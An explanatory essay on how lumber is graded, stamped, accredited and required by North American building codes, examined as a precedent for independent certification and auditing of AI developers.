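# Lumber Grading and Building Codes in North America as a Precedent for Certifying AI Systems

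## Who stands behind a stamped board, and the argument from lumber to AI

Lumber grading sorts sawn boards into classes, or grades, by strength or appearance. In the United States and Canada, building codes require structural lumber, the wood that carries a building's loads, to bear a stamp showing its grade. Mill employees, not government inspectors, grade this wood. Private agencies supervise the mills, and another body supervises the agencies. Some writers on AI policy want a similar system for artificial intelligence, in which private bodies would examine AI systems or the companies that build them and issue certificates for others to rely on. Whether lumber is a good precedent depends on the details of how its system works, including the abbreviations on a board.

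### Reading a grade stamp

The sample stamp in *Interpreting Grade Stamps*, from the Western Wood Products Association (WWPA), has five elements: the WWPA symbol, the number 12, and the abbreviations STAND, D FIR and S-DRY. WWPA represents sawmills in the western states and supervises their grading. The *American Softwood Lumber Standard* (2025), from the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires the same five kinds of information on ordinary grade marks. The lumber trade calls this standard PS 20, and the current edition is PS 20-25.

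The symbol on the stamp identifies the agency that supervises the mill's grading. The agency owns the mark, and the mill uses it with the agency's permission. A building inspector can compare the symbol with published facsimiles of the accredited agencies' marks.

The number 12 identifies the mill. WWPA publishes a list of its mill numbers, and the Canadian Lumber Standards Accreditation Board (CLSAB), which accredits Canada's grading agencies, publishes a similar list. CLSAB's *Buy Canadian Program Facility List* (2026) shows that a board marked AFPA 23 came from Canfor's sawmill in Whitecourt, Alberta. This Old House's *How to Read a Lumber Stamp* points out that the mill number helps a builder trace a bad batch of studs. The trace may well stop at the mill, since the stamp doesn't have to include a date or batch number.

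STAND is short for Standard, one of the grades for light framing, and D FIR is Douglas fir. An engineer needs both the grade and the species to find the board's design values, the published figures for strength and stiffness used in structural calculations. No. 2 grade accounts for most framing lumber sold in the United States, according to *See The Stamp. Trust The Quality* from the Northeastern Lumber Manufacturers Association (NELMA), another grading agency. The tables builders use to check how far a joist may span assume No. 2. If a builder substitutes a lower grade, the published values no longer apply, and the engineer's calculation for that floor is no longer valid.

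The species element of a stamp often names a group of species. Canadian lumber marked S-P-F, for spruce-pine-fir, may come from any of eight species that grow together and perform alike. A shipment may be all of one species or any mixture, because there is no practical way to work out the proportions, according to the National Lumber Grades Authority (NLGA)'s *Standard Grading Rules for Canadian Lumber* (2025).

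S-DRY means that the board's moisture content was at most 19 percent when the mill planed it to size. KD marks the same limit for kiln-dried wood, and S-GRN ("surfaced green") marks wetter wood. Wood shrinks as it dries, and NIST allows for about 1 percent of shrinkage for every four percentage points of moisture lost, so a typical board that goes from 19 to 11 percent inside a heated house narrows by about 2 percent. The meaning of "dry" also depends on the grade. Smulski's *Lumber Grade Stamps* describes an architect who chose a cheaper, knotty grade of cedar siding and assured the owner that it would not shrink because it was stamped S-DRY. On that grade the stamp meant only that the boards met the 19 percent limit, whereas most boards of the better grade would have been at 12 percent or less. The joints in the siding opened within six months.

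### From the mill to the wall

Lumber is graded under rules set by a rules-writing agency. For each species, the rules limit the size and position of knots, the slope of the grain, and how much of an edge may be missing. Six such sets of rules are in force under the American system. A National Grading Rule Committee maintains common names and descriptions for dimension lumber, the two-to-four-inch stock that makes up most house frames, so that a grade such as No. 2 means the same thing in pine and fir.

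A grader employed by the mill applies the rules to each piece. WWPA alone has certified nearly 500 graders at its member companies, according to WWPA's *Quality Assurance*. Its field staff inspect lumber representing more than 8 billion board feet of production a year (a board foot is a piece one foot square and an inch thick).

The grading agency trains and certifies the graders, licenses the mill to use the stamp, and visits regularly to check the results. WWPA both writes grading rules and supervises grading, while others only supervise, using another agency's rules. According to ALSC's *Lumber Program*, 24 accredited agencies now cover about 900 mills and some 1,000 heat-treatment operations in more than 15 countries.

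The American Lumber Standard Committee (ALSC) maintains PS 20. The Secretary of Commerce appoints its members from among producers, distributors and users of lumber. Its three-member Board of Review accredits the agencies, approves their grading rules and design values, and can revoke an accreditation. Board members may not belong to the committee or have ties to an accredited agency.

PS 20 is a voluntary standard, and NIST has no regulatory power to enforce it. It becomes enforceable when a sales contract or a building code refers to it. In most of the United States, that happens through a model code, a text that a private body writes for governments to adopt. The International Code Council publishes the two most relevant model codes, the International Building Code and, for houses, the International Residential Code.

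A state or city then turns the model code into law, with any changes it chooses. Indiana's rule for houses, *Section R802.1.1; sawn lumber* in the Indiana Administrative Code, requires lumber to have an accredited agency's grade mark and design values certified by an accreditation body that complies with PS 20. Chicago adopts the lumber section of the International Building Code by reference but rewrites parts of it. The city's version, *Minimum standards and quality*, allows a written certificate of inspection instead of the stamp on rough-sawn, precut or remanufactured lumber and on pieces more than three inches thick. The Georgia Department of Community Affairs' *Appendix AY* exempts sheds and other accessory structures without living space from the grade-mark requirement.

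The last layer is the building inspector, who examines the frame on site. Smulski explains that inspectors generally refuse ungraded lumber because they have no reliable way of knowing whether it will hold the load. By then it is also too late to grade the wood properly. In Canada, according to CLSAB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), an agency called to an unstamped frame can offer only a written opinion, because a grader has to see every side of a piece, which is impossible once it is part of a structure.

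The Canadian system has the same structure as the American one. NLGA is the country's only recognised rules-writing body. CLSAB, like the Board of Review, accredits agencies and approves NLGA's rules. The Canadian equivalent of PS 20 is CSA O141, which is referenced in the National Building Code, the basis for the provinces' own codes. The American Board of Review also approves NLGA's rules, so lumber graded under them is acceptable under both countries' codes. Requirements for lumber entering Canada are getting stricter. The 2025 edition of the National Building Code is the first to require expressly that imported structural lumber meet CSA O141, and CLSAB's *Change to National Building Code of Canada for Imported Structural Lumber* (2026) proposes 29 October 2026 as the starting date.

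### Terms that are easy to confuse

A standard is a published set of requirements that nobody has to follow until a contract or a law refers to it. A building code is law in places that have adopted it. PS 20 contains detailed requirements for grade marks, but a builder can frame a house with unmarked lumber unless a code like Chicago's forbids it.

Certification and accreditation are harder to keep apart, since both produce a sealed document. NIST's PS 20-25 defines certification as a third party's written assurance that a product, process or service meets stated requirements, and accreditation as an authoritative body's formal recognition that a person or organisation is competent to carry out specific tasks. Accreditation therefore applies to the people who certify the lumber rather than to the lumber itself, and an accredited agency can still let a bad board through.

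Grading, testing and auditing are also separate activities. Grading assigns one board to a class. Usually a person does it by eye, though some mills use machines that bend each piece slightly and measure its stiffness. Visual grading involves judgement, and NLGA accepts a difference of opinion of up to five percent between graders as reasonable. Testing means loading sample boards until they break, and the results are the basis for design values. According to CLSAB, Canadian researchers began testing full-size graded lumber this way in the 1970s and destroyed thousands of pieces. The grader at the mill doesn't repeat these tests, but infers from a board's knots and grain that it belongs with others whose strength has been measured. Auditing checks the work of graders and agencies. ALSC (2025) lists a yearly audit of each agency's records, in addition to its own unannounced visits to mills.

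### The corresponding terms in AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on very large amounts of data, so its makers cannot tell from the code what it will do. The company that builds and trains the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is its developer. Customers usually use a system, which is the model together with its standing instructions, filters and tools such as web search.

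An AI evaluation is a test of what a model or system can do or tends to do. It might be a set of chemistry questions, or a simulated office where testers check whether the model stays within its instructions.

An AI audit is wider in scope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) deals with frontier developers, those whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. It defines a frontier audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have access to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including how it guards its models against theft and how it uses unreleased models. The paper also proposes an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors", roughly the position that the Board of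 Review holds in lumber. It sorts audits into four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest.

*A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) treats certification as the last step of an audit, an official statement that a system meets set requirements. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) reported that the international standards organisations had not yet established a full process for issuing certificates.

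Several American proposals would have independent verification organisations (IVOs) certify AI developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes and criticises the leading version, in which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private IVOs that compete to certify developers against them. The nonprofit Fathom has drafted model legislation for this system, much as the International Code Council drafts model codes. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five IVOs.

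### The argument from precedent

Dean Ball, a proponent of private governance for AI, writes in Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action* that "every AI policy researcher has their favorite analogy," and lists cars, airplanes, nuclear weapons and books. Supporters of certification use others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) relies on Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 when electrical equipment was a new fire hazard. The laboratory wrote standards and tested products against them, and public codes later required such certification. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* cites building codes and independent building inspectors, among other cases, to argue for third-party certification of AI. Forum AI evaluates models itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

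Lumber allows a closer look at the reasoning because its rule books, accreditation requirements and code provisions are all public. According to the argument, a building inspector who cannot measure a joist's strength may reasonably rely on its stamp because the system behind the stamp has certain features. A hospital or regulator that cannot examine an AI model could reasonably rely on its certificate if the certification system had the same features. These features can be written as five premises, each of which must be true of wood and achievable for AI for the argument to hold.

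1. Tests predict performance in use. The boards that researchers break in a laboratory have to behave like the boards that hold up floors. What a model does in an evaluation has to resemble what it does for its users.

2. The certified thing is the thing used. The joist in the house is the piece that the grader stamped, and nobody has sawn it into something else since. An AI certificate needs a comparable tie to the model, system or company that the customer is dealing with.

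3. The checkers are independent and supervised. Under PS 20 a producer may not control the agency that inspects its lumber, and the agency answers to the Board of Review. In AI, somebody other than the developer would have to do the checking, with somebody else watching over them.

4. Someone catches false certificates. A stamp is only ink, and a dishonest or careless mill can put it on the wrong board. The premise is that this comes to light often enough, and costs the mill enough, for the other stamps to remain believable.

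5. Law gives the certificate force. A builder who frames a house with unstamped lumber risks failing the inspection. For an AI certificate to work in the same way, a developer without one would have to lose something that matters to it, such as permission to sell or protection in court.

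## How building codes came to require grade stamps

Sawmills in the South began stamping grades on their lumber in 1925. Los Angeles added a grade stamp requirement to its building code in 1938, but the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures home mortgages, did not require stamps on all framing lumber until 1960. Between those two dates, a legal dispute arose over who should control the stamp, because an industry that decides whose lumber the law allows can shut out its competitors.

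### Thin boards and false grades

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most builders bought lumber from nearby mills, and sizes caused little trouble. Then the forests near the cities ran out, and lumber began to travel by rail. *History of Yard Lumber Size Standards* (Smith and Wood, 1964) explains that boards then got thinner because lighter loads cost less to ship. Some mills sold a thousand board feet for less than $10 when the freight cost more than $20. Each sixteenth of an inch that a mill took off the thickness saved about 200 pounds per thousand board feet, so mills far from their markets had a strong reason to cut thin.

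Building codes allowed smaller lumber as the market sold smaller sizes. Samuel Roberts, a Pennsylvania lumberman, told a trade meeting in 1922 that Philadelphia's code had once called for ordinary joists of 3 by 9 inches, had later allowed 2 by 10, and by then allowed 1⅝ by 9½. He blamed retailers for the change.

Grades were even easier to falsify, since most buyers could not tell one from another and the boards usually had no marks. Inspectors who settled claims for the Southern Pine Association, a trade association of sawmills, often found that a dealer had bought lumber as one grade and invoiced it as another. A brand on each board would have made this harder, but in 1918 the mills could not agree on one. *Lumber Grade-Marking History*, published by the Southern Pine Inspection Bureau (SPIB), which later took over the association's grading work, gives several reasons. Some people thought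 that an association brand would look like a monopoly, and an earlier association of pine mills had already had legal trouble. The main obstacle, in SPIB's view, was that mills supported a common brand only where it helped them against their competitors. The cypress producers had already spent about $100,000 on branding and had so much trouble getting mills to cooperate that they wanted to stop.

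In 1921 Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, opened an investigation into whether lumber sellers were using the associations' grades to deceive the public and whether buyers were getting short measure. The Southern Pine Association blamed the middlemen. A committee of its members drew up a nine-point plan under which each board would show its grade and a mill number, each railway car would contain a tally of its load, and buyers could trace a shipment through the association. These are recognisably the elements of today's stamp. SPIB also records that retailers had a commercial reason to like the plan. Large companies such as Weyerhaeuser had begun to brand lumber in their own names, and dealers feared having to stock every brand.

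In an April 1922 speech, printed by SPIB, Secretary Hoover asked the National Lumber Manufacturers Association to brand lumber with its grade and quantity. He said Congress could probably pass a "pure food law" for building materials, but added, "I would much rather see the trades themselves establish their own standards." At the same session, the members resolved to support grade marks, mill identification and inspection by the associations. The wholesalers went further and asked for a national inspection bureau, created by Congress, and for the Federal Trade Commission to police misbranding. Hoover thought the industry could do its own inspecting.

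A Central Committee on Lumber Standards, the forerunner of ALSC, held its first formal meeting that October. It brought together lumber producers, dealers, architects, engineers, railroads and contractors. Much of the debate was about how thick a finished one-inch board should be. Retailers wanted 13/16 of an inch, while most of the large producers would accept 25/32, which is 1/32 of an inch thinner. The committee made the thinner board standard and kept the thicker one as "extra standard". The first American Lumber Standard took effect on 1 July 1924, and Hoover praised it for "keeping the Government out of business". During the 1928 presidential campaign he called the lumber industry's efforts "Exhibit A of industrial self-government."

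The standard gave the country common sizes and grade names. Smith and Wood report that a national inspection service had also been an early objective, but that the organisers found it impracticable. Each association therefore continued to inspect its own members' lumber under its own mark.

### Voluntary marking and its limits

The Southern Pine Association acted first. Its directors recommended that mills begin marking their lumber at once and pay three cents per thousand board feet, for up to six months from March 1925, to advertise the marks. According to SPIB, the campaign included meetings in most of the cities where southern pine was sold, and one in Boston drew 650 dealers, architects, contractors and officials. The Commerce Department distributed a pamphlet in support. Mills that accounted for 72 percent of the association's production were soon marking their lumber.

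By the following year the campaign was weakening. SPIB counts 55 of 84 member mills as marking their lumber, accounting for 67 percent of production, and some of the others had stopped marking. Several mills reported that their customers disliked marked lumber, although others had customers who insisted on it. The association could not compel mills to mark, so any mill that found it a nuisance could stop.

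The association had some evidence that supervision improved grading. In 1925 it reported that its subscribers' shipments contained half as much below-grade lumber as those of other mills, and it credited its inspectors' monthly visits. The association was promoting its own service, and better mills may have been more likely to join. But its inspectors had some basis for comparing the two groups, since in 1922 alone they handled 992 disputed shipments from subscribers and 694 from other mills.

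The New Deal briefly made lumber marking compulsory. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, an industry could write a code of fair competition that became binding once the President approved it. The lumber code committed the industry to marking its products. *Rules for Marking Lumber* reproduces the regulations that the Lumber Code Authority proposed. Nearly all lumber for domestic use would need an association's mark showing species, grade, size and seasoning, and only an official inspector could remove it. A producer could obtain an exemption by showing that marking was impractical for its products or facilities and that the exemption would not create unfair competition.

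The Southern Pine Association prepared for the rule by running free schools for graders. It licensed a mill to use its stamp only if the mill employed at least one grader who had passed three tests with an average of 95 percent. But SPIB's account of 1934 is mostly about problems with the code. Producers complied unevenly, the authorities went to court to enforce it, and disputes over wages, prices and production quotas drew attention away from grade marking. Many mills regarded the association's mark as a sign of membership rather than a guarantee of grade. In May 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the system of industrial codes, and marking became voluntary again.

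Large buyers then partly replaced the lost regulation. By 1936 federal departments were asking for marked lumber on their projects, according to SPIB, and retailers complained that they could not supply it from stock even though they bought from licensed mills. In response, the association urged its subscribers to mark every foot they shipped unless the buyer objected.

Lumber dealers in Los Angeles went further. Kenneth Smith (1936), in *Grade-Marked Lumber*, a speech to California lumber retailers, recalled that the city's yards used to sell all common Douglas fir as "Oregon Pine", with no grade stated. From about 1930 a voluntary scheme allowed yards to mark their stock, and after five years Smith judged it helpful but insufficient. In April 1936 the leading dealers agreed to sell only officially marked Douglas fir boards, framing and timbers, and paid ten cents per thousand board feet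 into an advertising fund. Marked lumber rose from under 25 percent of their sales to over 75 percent within about six months.

Smith told the retailers that they should support marking out of self-interest, since it protected an honest dealer from one who sold No. 3 lumber at a No. 2 price. He urged them to seek requirements in all building codes that would encourage the purchase of marked lumber, as a kind of compulsory pure food law. Los Angeles passed such a requirement two years later. *New Los Angeles Building Code Regulation* (1938) reports that the ordinance provided for grade-marked lumber in all framing members, including joists, studs and rafters. The rules were to take full effect the following April, according to the California Lumber Merchant's *New Lumber Requirements in Revised L. A. Building Code*. The trade had campaigned for this law, and the Justice Department would soon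 object to that kind of campaign.

### Why the courts demanded an impartial body

In late 1939 the federal government began a nationwide antitrust investigation of the building industry, and in February 1940 it brought criminal and civil cases against the Southern Pine Association. According to SPIB's summary, the complaint alleged that the association had used its grading rules and marks to gain control over lumber distribution, and had told the public that all lumber construction needed marked wood. The complaint also alleged that the association's inspectors had examined lumber on building sites over a wide area, and that it had publicised the findings that made unmarked lumber look inferior and concealed the rest. The association was also accused of treating retailers as the proper channel for most sales and blacklisting mills, many of them small, that sold directly to consumers.

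The association denied breaking the law but did not contest the charges. *Federal Court Decree Does Not Ban Inspection, Grading and Grade-Marking*, a trade report from New Orleans, gives the fine as $10,000. The parties settled the civil case by consent, so no court tested the allegations. The settlement is therefore better evidence of what the government feared than of what the association had done.

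The U.S. District Court's *United States of America v. Southern Pine Association* (1940) sets out the settlement terms. The association had four months to move all its grading work into a separate bureau, the present SPIB, with its own accounts. Any southern pine mill could use the bureau's services on equal terms without joining a trade association, and the fees could cover only the actual cost. Inspectors could promote southern pine against other species or materials, but they could not promote the lumber of particular mills or try to destroy a competent rival agency. When stamping a board of unusual size, the bureau had to print the actual dimensions and could not use the term "sub-standard".

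These terms separated the inspectors from the sales campaign but left the mills in charge of the bureau. Its subscribers elected one governor from each of eleven states. Their votes were based on the volume of lumber they shipped, so large mills had more say than small ones over the rules that all subscribers had to follow. A trade association in the industry could also have a governor if it had operated for at least two years, ran programmes for its members, and two-thirds of its members subscribed to the bureau.

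The government went further with the National Lumber Manufacturers Association, the national body that Hoover had addressed in 1922. According to the American Lumber Standard Committee's *History*, a consent decree required the association to create an impartial agency to oversee standardisation, certification and accreditation for softwood lumber. The U.S. District Court's *United States of America v. National Lumber Manufacturers Association* (1948), an order that later modified the decree on another point, dates the original to 6 May 1941. *New Bureau Takes Over West Coast Grading and Inspection* (1941) reports that, under another consent decree, a separate bureau would take over grading from the West Coast Lumbermen's Association in October 1941.

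The U.S. District Court's 1942 decree in *United States v. National Retail Lumber Dealers Association* shows the reason for the impartial agency most clearly. The court barred the retailers' associations from asking public authorities to require or prefer lumber with a manufacturers' association mark. Smith had recommended something close to such a requirement in California. The associations could still lobby for a law requiring grade marks if the marks came from inspection agencies that an impartial body, set up or designated with the court's approval, had found competent and non-discriminatory.

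Timberlake (1944), in *Standardization and Simplification under the Anti-Trust Laws*, reviewed these and other decrees and concluded that the government did not object to standards themselves. It accepted grade marking that was open to all manufacturers on equal terms, done in good faith, and not used to exclude competitors, but it objected when manufacturers agreed to sell only standard products. On that reading, the mills could offer a stamp but could not agree to sell only stamped lumber, so a general requirement had to come from public authority.

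The court's condition was not met until twelve years later, in 1953, when the court found ALSC and its Board of Review impartial and suitable for carrying out the decree. The Secretary of Commerce appointed ALSC's members, and the Board was independently elected. ALSC still operates under that decree today. Lumber's accreditor is therefore independent in good part because of antitrust prosecutors, since the industry's own plans in the 1920s had left inspection with the associations. If a group of leading AI developers founded its own certifier and then asked legislators to make the certificate compulsory, it would invite the same objection.

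### Federal mortgages and a stronger Board of Review

FHA had a financial interest in sound houses because it had to pay when borrowers defaulted. Until 1960, its minimum property standards for the homes it insured required grade marks nationally only for some uses, such as the main members of roof trusses. In a letter of December 1959, reprinted with an advertisement in the Western Pine Association's *Make your idea the right-for-color woods of the Western Pine Region*, FHA extended the requirement to joists, beams, rafters, wall framing and sheathing from 1 April 1960. One of the agency's reasons was that engineers were designing more structures around an assumed strength, for which they needed lumber of a known grade. Another was that FHA's inspectors would no longer have to grade lumber on site to check whether a house met the standards.

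Only marks from agencies that ALSC had recognised would count, and the letter warned that a mill's own mark was not a grade stamp. FHA now relied on the impartial body that the court had approved seven years earlier.

The rule also affected Canada, whose mills sold a lot of framing lumber to American builders. *F.H.A. Requirements on Grade-Marking of Framing and Board Lumber Now Effective* lists nine Canadian associations whose marks FHA, an American mortgage insurer, would accept until September 1960. That date was in effect a deadline for Canada to set up an accreditor, because a new Canadian Lumber Standards Committee was supposed to have vetted the associations by then, filling the role that ALSC had in the United States.

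More people now depended on the stamp, but *The story behind the grade stamp*, a later trade article, reports that lumber grading in the early 1960s was so confused that building code officials asked the federal government for help. To keep the government out, ALSC gave the Board of Review more authority to monitor the agencies, with checks at the mills and where the lumber was delivered. Contracts between mills and their agencies guaranteed ALSC inspectors access. When inspectors found below-grade lumber at a retailer's yard, they called in the responsible agency, which had to regrade it at no cost to the retailer. In serious cases, the Board could withdraw an agency's approval.

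Hoover's warning had worked similarly in 1922. Both times, the industry tightened its own rules when federal intervention looked likely, and the second time it also gave a body the power to act against the grading agencies. The article's account is friendly, and it does not report how much bad lumber was on the market before or after the change.

Size also caused trouble. Mills had shipped large quantities of unseasoned ("green") lumber since the Second World War, and a board planed to the standard size while green ends up too small when it dries. Smith and Wood describe a 1964 proposal to make green boards larger at the mill, so that they would match dry boards once both reached the same moisture content. The 1970 edition, PS 20-70, adopted separate green and dry sizes and introduced the National Grading Rule for dimension lumber.

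### How a voluntary standard becomes law

A 1934 Supreme Court case that Timberlake describes showed the limits of a voluntary Commerce Department standard. Lumber companies were selling ponderosa pine as "California White Pine", and they defended the name by pointing out that it was on a Commerce Department list of lumber names. The Court gave the list little weight because the department's recommendations were wholly advisory.

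Model codes supply the wording that makes such a recommendation mandatory. Section 2303.1.1 of the International Building Code requires load-supporting sawn lumber to have the grade mark of an agency approved by an accreditation body that complies with PS 20 or an equivalent. The International Residential Code has much the same requirement in its chapters on floors, walls and roofs, and Indiana's rule is a state version of the one for roofs. The codes leave the limits on knots and the procedures for checking a mill to PS 20 and the system behind it.

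A model code provision has no force until a state or municipality enacts it. Local governments were borrowing code language long before the present model codes existed. In the 1920s a Commerce Department committee published recommendations for building codes, and after ten years a department survey found that more than 250 municipalities had used them in revising their codes. Some cities have also written their own chapters. Cleveland's *Wood Construction* (1986) has a section on the minimum quality of lumber and another on marking species and grade on the drawings.

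Referring to an outside standard saves legislators a great deal of technical work, but the reference can become outdated. For example, section 200.943 of the federal *Minimum Property Standards* for housing, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still requires builders to use lumber marked under PS 20-94, although NIST has since published several newer editions. The same rules cite model codes from the early 1990s, whose three publishers later merged into the International Code Council. The delay does little harm for lumber because a No. 2 joist has changed only slightly since 1994. A law that named a particular edition of an AI evaluation would become outdated much sooner, because developers release new models every few months and models quickly master the older tests.

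Section 200.943 is stricter than the model codes in one respect. It requires ALSC to carry out the periodic tests and inspections, whereas the International Building Code would accept any accreditor that complies with PS 20. Yet FHA's parent department, Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which issues the rules, examines state and local codes lightly. For apartment buildings, it accepts a local code that regulates every subject on a checklist, including lumber. A code meets the lumber requirement if it sets any standard for lumber, even one that doesn't require a grade mark.

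Federal mortgage rules have less reach than they did in 1960. A study published by HUD found that their standards for one- and two-family houses applied to about half of one percent of home mortgages nationwide. For most new houses, the stamp requirement now comes from the state or local building code.

### What the building inspector checks

An inspector checks the lumber in a new house after the frame and roof are up and the pipes and wires are in, but before insulation and wallboard cover the studs. Under the International Residential Code, the builder may not cover the frame until the building official approves it. The inspector compares the framing with the approved plans and checks the wood itself mostly by reading its stamps. The species and grade must match what the plans or span tables assume.

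This inspection does not measure strength. An inspector has no equipment for bending a joist already nailed in place, and FHA's 1959 letter was expressly meant to spare inspectors from grading in the field. If a mill has put a No. 2 stamp on a No. 3 board, the inspector may notice a very large knot but will otherwise pass the board. Agencies and ALSC have to find such errors before the wood reaches the site.

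The Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety (1957) announced that lumber of the lowest framing grades, Utility or No. 4, would need both a grade mark and the building inspector's approval. If the inspector rejected it, the builder had to remove it or support it with satisfactory material. Inspectors today have similar discretion, and Smulski found that they generally refuse framing with no stamp. The builder can then replace the lumber or, where the code allows, try to get an inspection certificate from an accredited agency. Either option costs far more after the frame is up than it would have at the lumber yard, so builders feel most of the pressure to use stamped wood before any inspector arrives.

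Inspectors also have to know the symbols of accredited agencies, because unaccredited organisations sometimes stamp grades on lumber too. *ALSC reports more non-ALS lumber grade marks appearing in California and Quebec* (Lukasik, 2021) describes lumber found at a port in New York State in 2020 with a stamp from an organisation that ALSC had not accredited. The stamp included "No. 2", so an inspector or contractor could have mistaken it for an ordinary grade mark. Similar stamps turned up in California and Quebec the following February.

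### Native lumber and the small sawmill

Some small sawmills cut local trees and sell the lumber to nearby builders, and several features of the grading system are harder on them than on large producers. In 1940 the Southern Pine Association's inspection service charged non-member mills nine cents per thousand board feet, a fee that was small compared with the price of lumber and rose only with output. But a mill also needs a qualified grader, whether it saws ten thousand board feet a week or a million, and an agency's inspectors have to travel as far to see a small mill as a large one.

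This difficulty dates back to at least the 1930s. The marking rules of 1934 exempted producers whose facilities made marking impractical, and in a 1940 complaint the government accused the Southern Pine Association of driving small mills out of the market. The decree that followed gave small mills the right to buy inspection at cost, but that did not make inspection worthwhile for a mill that sold a few loads a month.

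New Hampshire dealt with the problem by creating a second route to approval. The New Hampshire Revised Statutes' *Grading and Certification or Stamping of Native Lumber* (2020), which dates from 1994, lets a registered mill in the state certify its own lumber in writing. The certificate must be signed by a grader with a state permit and state that the wood's quality and safe working stresses are at least equal to No. 2 grade under PS 20, or stud grade for load-bearing walls. To get the permit, the grader must take training and pass an examination or other test of competence that the state's agriculture commissioner prescribes. The certificate goes to the local building official with the building permit application. A municipality whose code requires grade stamps must accept the certificate instead and treat the finished building as equivalent to one framed with stamped lumber.

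New Hampshire has kept the No. 2 benchmark and the trained grader but removed the private agency and its accreditor. In some ways the paper certificate is more informative than an ordinary stamp, which can be traced only to the mill. The certificate gives the date, the quantity, the grader's name and the place where the wood will go, so an official who found a bad joist could identify the other houses at risk. It also travels only a short distance, from a sawmill to a building official who may well know the mill's owner.

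The statute is weaker on oversight after the grader has qualified. It doesn't require regular visits to the mill or an outside inspector to regrade a sample of its lumber, although the commissioner may set further standards. The mill employs the person who signs, as an ordinary mill employs its graders, but no agency staff arrive unannounced. If the Southern Pine Association was right in 1925 that monthly checks halved the amount of below-grade lumber, this omission is serious. Later buyers may also be affected, because HUD's rule for insured mortgages, Section 200.943, requires an agency's registered symbol and a mark on every piece. A house framed with certified native lumber could therefore meet New Hampshire's code but not HUD's rule.

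A state can therefore give legal force to a certificate backed by much less supervision than a grade stamp. The local inspector has to accept both, and both are based on a claim that the wood is as strong as No. 2 lumber.

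## How a grade is turned into a strength an engineer can use

A laboratory can measure a board's strength only by breaking it, so nobody knows the exact strength of any joist in a finished house. A laboratory can measure stiffness without damaging the wood, according to Mississippi State University, whose researchers test southern pine. To estimate strength, an engineer has to rely on tests of other boards of the same grade, which researchers broke some years earlier. The first premise of the argument from precedent, that tests predict performance in use, therefore depends on how closely those boards resemble the ones in the house.

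### What graders look for

Kretschmann and Green's *Lumber Stress Grades and Design Properties* reports that pieces of lumber may differ in strength by several hundred percent. Visual graders narrow that range by looking for features that weaken wood. Knots matter a great deal because the grain bends around them and the saw cuts through the bent fibres. A knot at the top or bottom edge of a joist does more harm than one along the centreline, because bending stresses those edges most. Grain that slopes across the board also weakens it. Graders exclude most decay because it often does more damage than they can see.

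Wane, which is bark or missing wood along an edge, has less to do with strength. The rules limit it mainly for appearance and to leave enough surface for nailing, so a strong board with bark on one corner can end up in a low grade. This is one reason grades overlap in strength.

The limits on knots are based on the strength ratio, which is a board's strength divided by the strength it would have without flaws. For a knot at the edge, the ratio is (1 − k/h)², where k is the knot's size and h is the width of the face. This formula treats the knot as a hole. A knot that takes up a third of the face gives a ratio of about 44 percent, just under the 45 percent minimum for No. 2 joists. The minimum is 65 percent for Select Structural, the top grade, and 26 percent for No. 3. Kretschmann and Green point out that a board's true ratio is never known, so the grader is applying an estimate.

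Some mills also grade by machine. Most American grading machines record both a board's average stiffness and the lowest stiffness in any four-foot stretch. A person or a scanner still checks the knots, because a knot is too small to change a board's overall stiffness much but may be where the board breaks. Stiffness and edge knots together predict strength better than stiffness alone.

### From small clear samples to whole boards

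Until 1991, the design values for framing lumber came from tests on small pieces of wood with no knots or other flaws. Analysts found the strength that 95 percent of these clear samples would exceed and multiplied it by the lowest strength ratio that the grade allowed. In Kretschmann and Green's example, a clear-wood strength of 7,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and a ratio of 40 percent give 2,800 psi, before reductions for safety and long-term loading. The industry still uses this method for large timbers and most hardwoods.

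Evans, Kretschmann and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of the Part I Southern Pine In-Grade Program Data*, recall that by the late 1970s some engineers suspected that individual graded boards were weaker than their published values. Yet tests of whole floors and walls, and of one complete house, suggested that builders were using more wood than they needed. In 1977 the US Forest Service's Forest Products Laboratory and three of the agencies that write grading rules agreed to settle the matter by breaking lumber of the kind mills were selling.

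The work became known as the In-Grade Testing Program and lasted until the late 1980s. Its organisers wanted to sample what mills produced rather than what grew in the forest. At each mill, they removed the outer layers of a stack, which the metal bands might have damaged, and took ten boards in a row, roughly what a carpenter might use in one wall or floor. An agency supervisor regraded the boards, and the team took more until it had ten definitely of the right grade. In the laboratory, technicians placed the load without regard to where the worst knot was, so in some boards the knot was near the end, where it did little harm, as would happen in a real floor.

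Published accounts of the In-Grade Testing programme differ on how many pieces of lumber were tested. The Forest Products Laboratory's *Strength of Visually Graded Structural Lumber* (1998) reports more than 42,000 pieces from 24 species. The American Wood Council's *Where can I find background on In-Grade Testing for the NDS supplement* (2021) gives 70,000 pieces from 33 species groups over eight years. JLC's *New Numbers for Dimensional Lumber* also gives over 70,000, but describes a 12-year programme and lists the Canadian Wood Council among the partners, so the larger figure may include Canadian tests.

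The full-size tests showed that 2x4s were stronger than engineers had assumed and that wider boards were weaker. Under the clear-wood method, a 2x8 came out about 8 percent weaker per square inch than a 2x4. The formula fitted to the full-size tests puts the difference at about 19 percent, even for boards of equal length. The new design values appeared in a supplement to the 1991 *National Design Specification*, the engineering standard for wood that building codes refer to.

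### Working out a design value

ASTM, a private standards organisation, turned the programme's methods into a standard called D1990. The procedure described here comes from the 2016 edition, *Standard Practice for Establishing Allowable Properties for Visually-Graded Dimension Lumber*, which ASTM has since replaced.

The first step is a sampling plan. A full set of values requires tests on at least two grades and three widths of each. The In-Grade teams tested Select Structural and No. 2 in 2x4, 2x8 and 2x10, with at least 360 boards for each combination of size, grade and property in the major species groups. They took boards from every part of the growing region in proportion to its lumber output.

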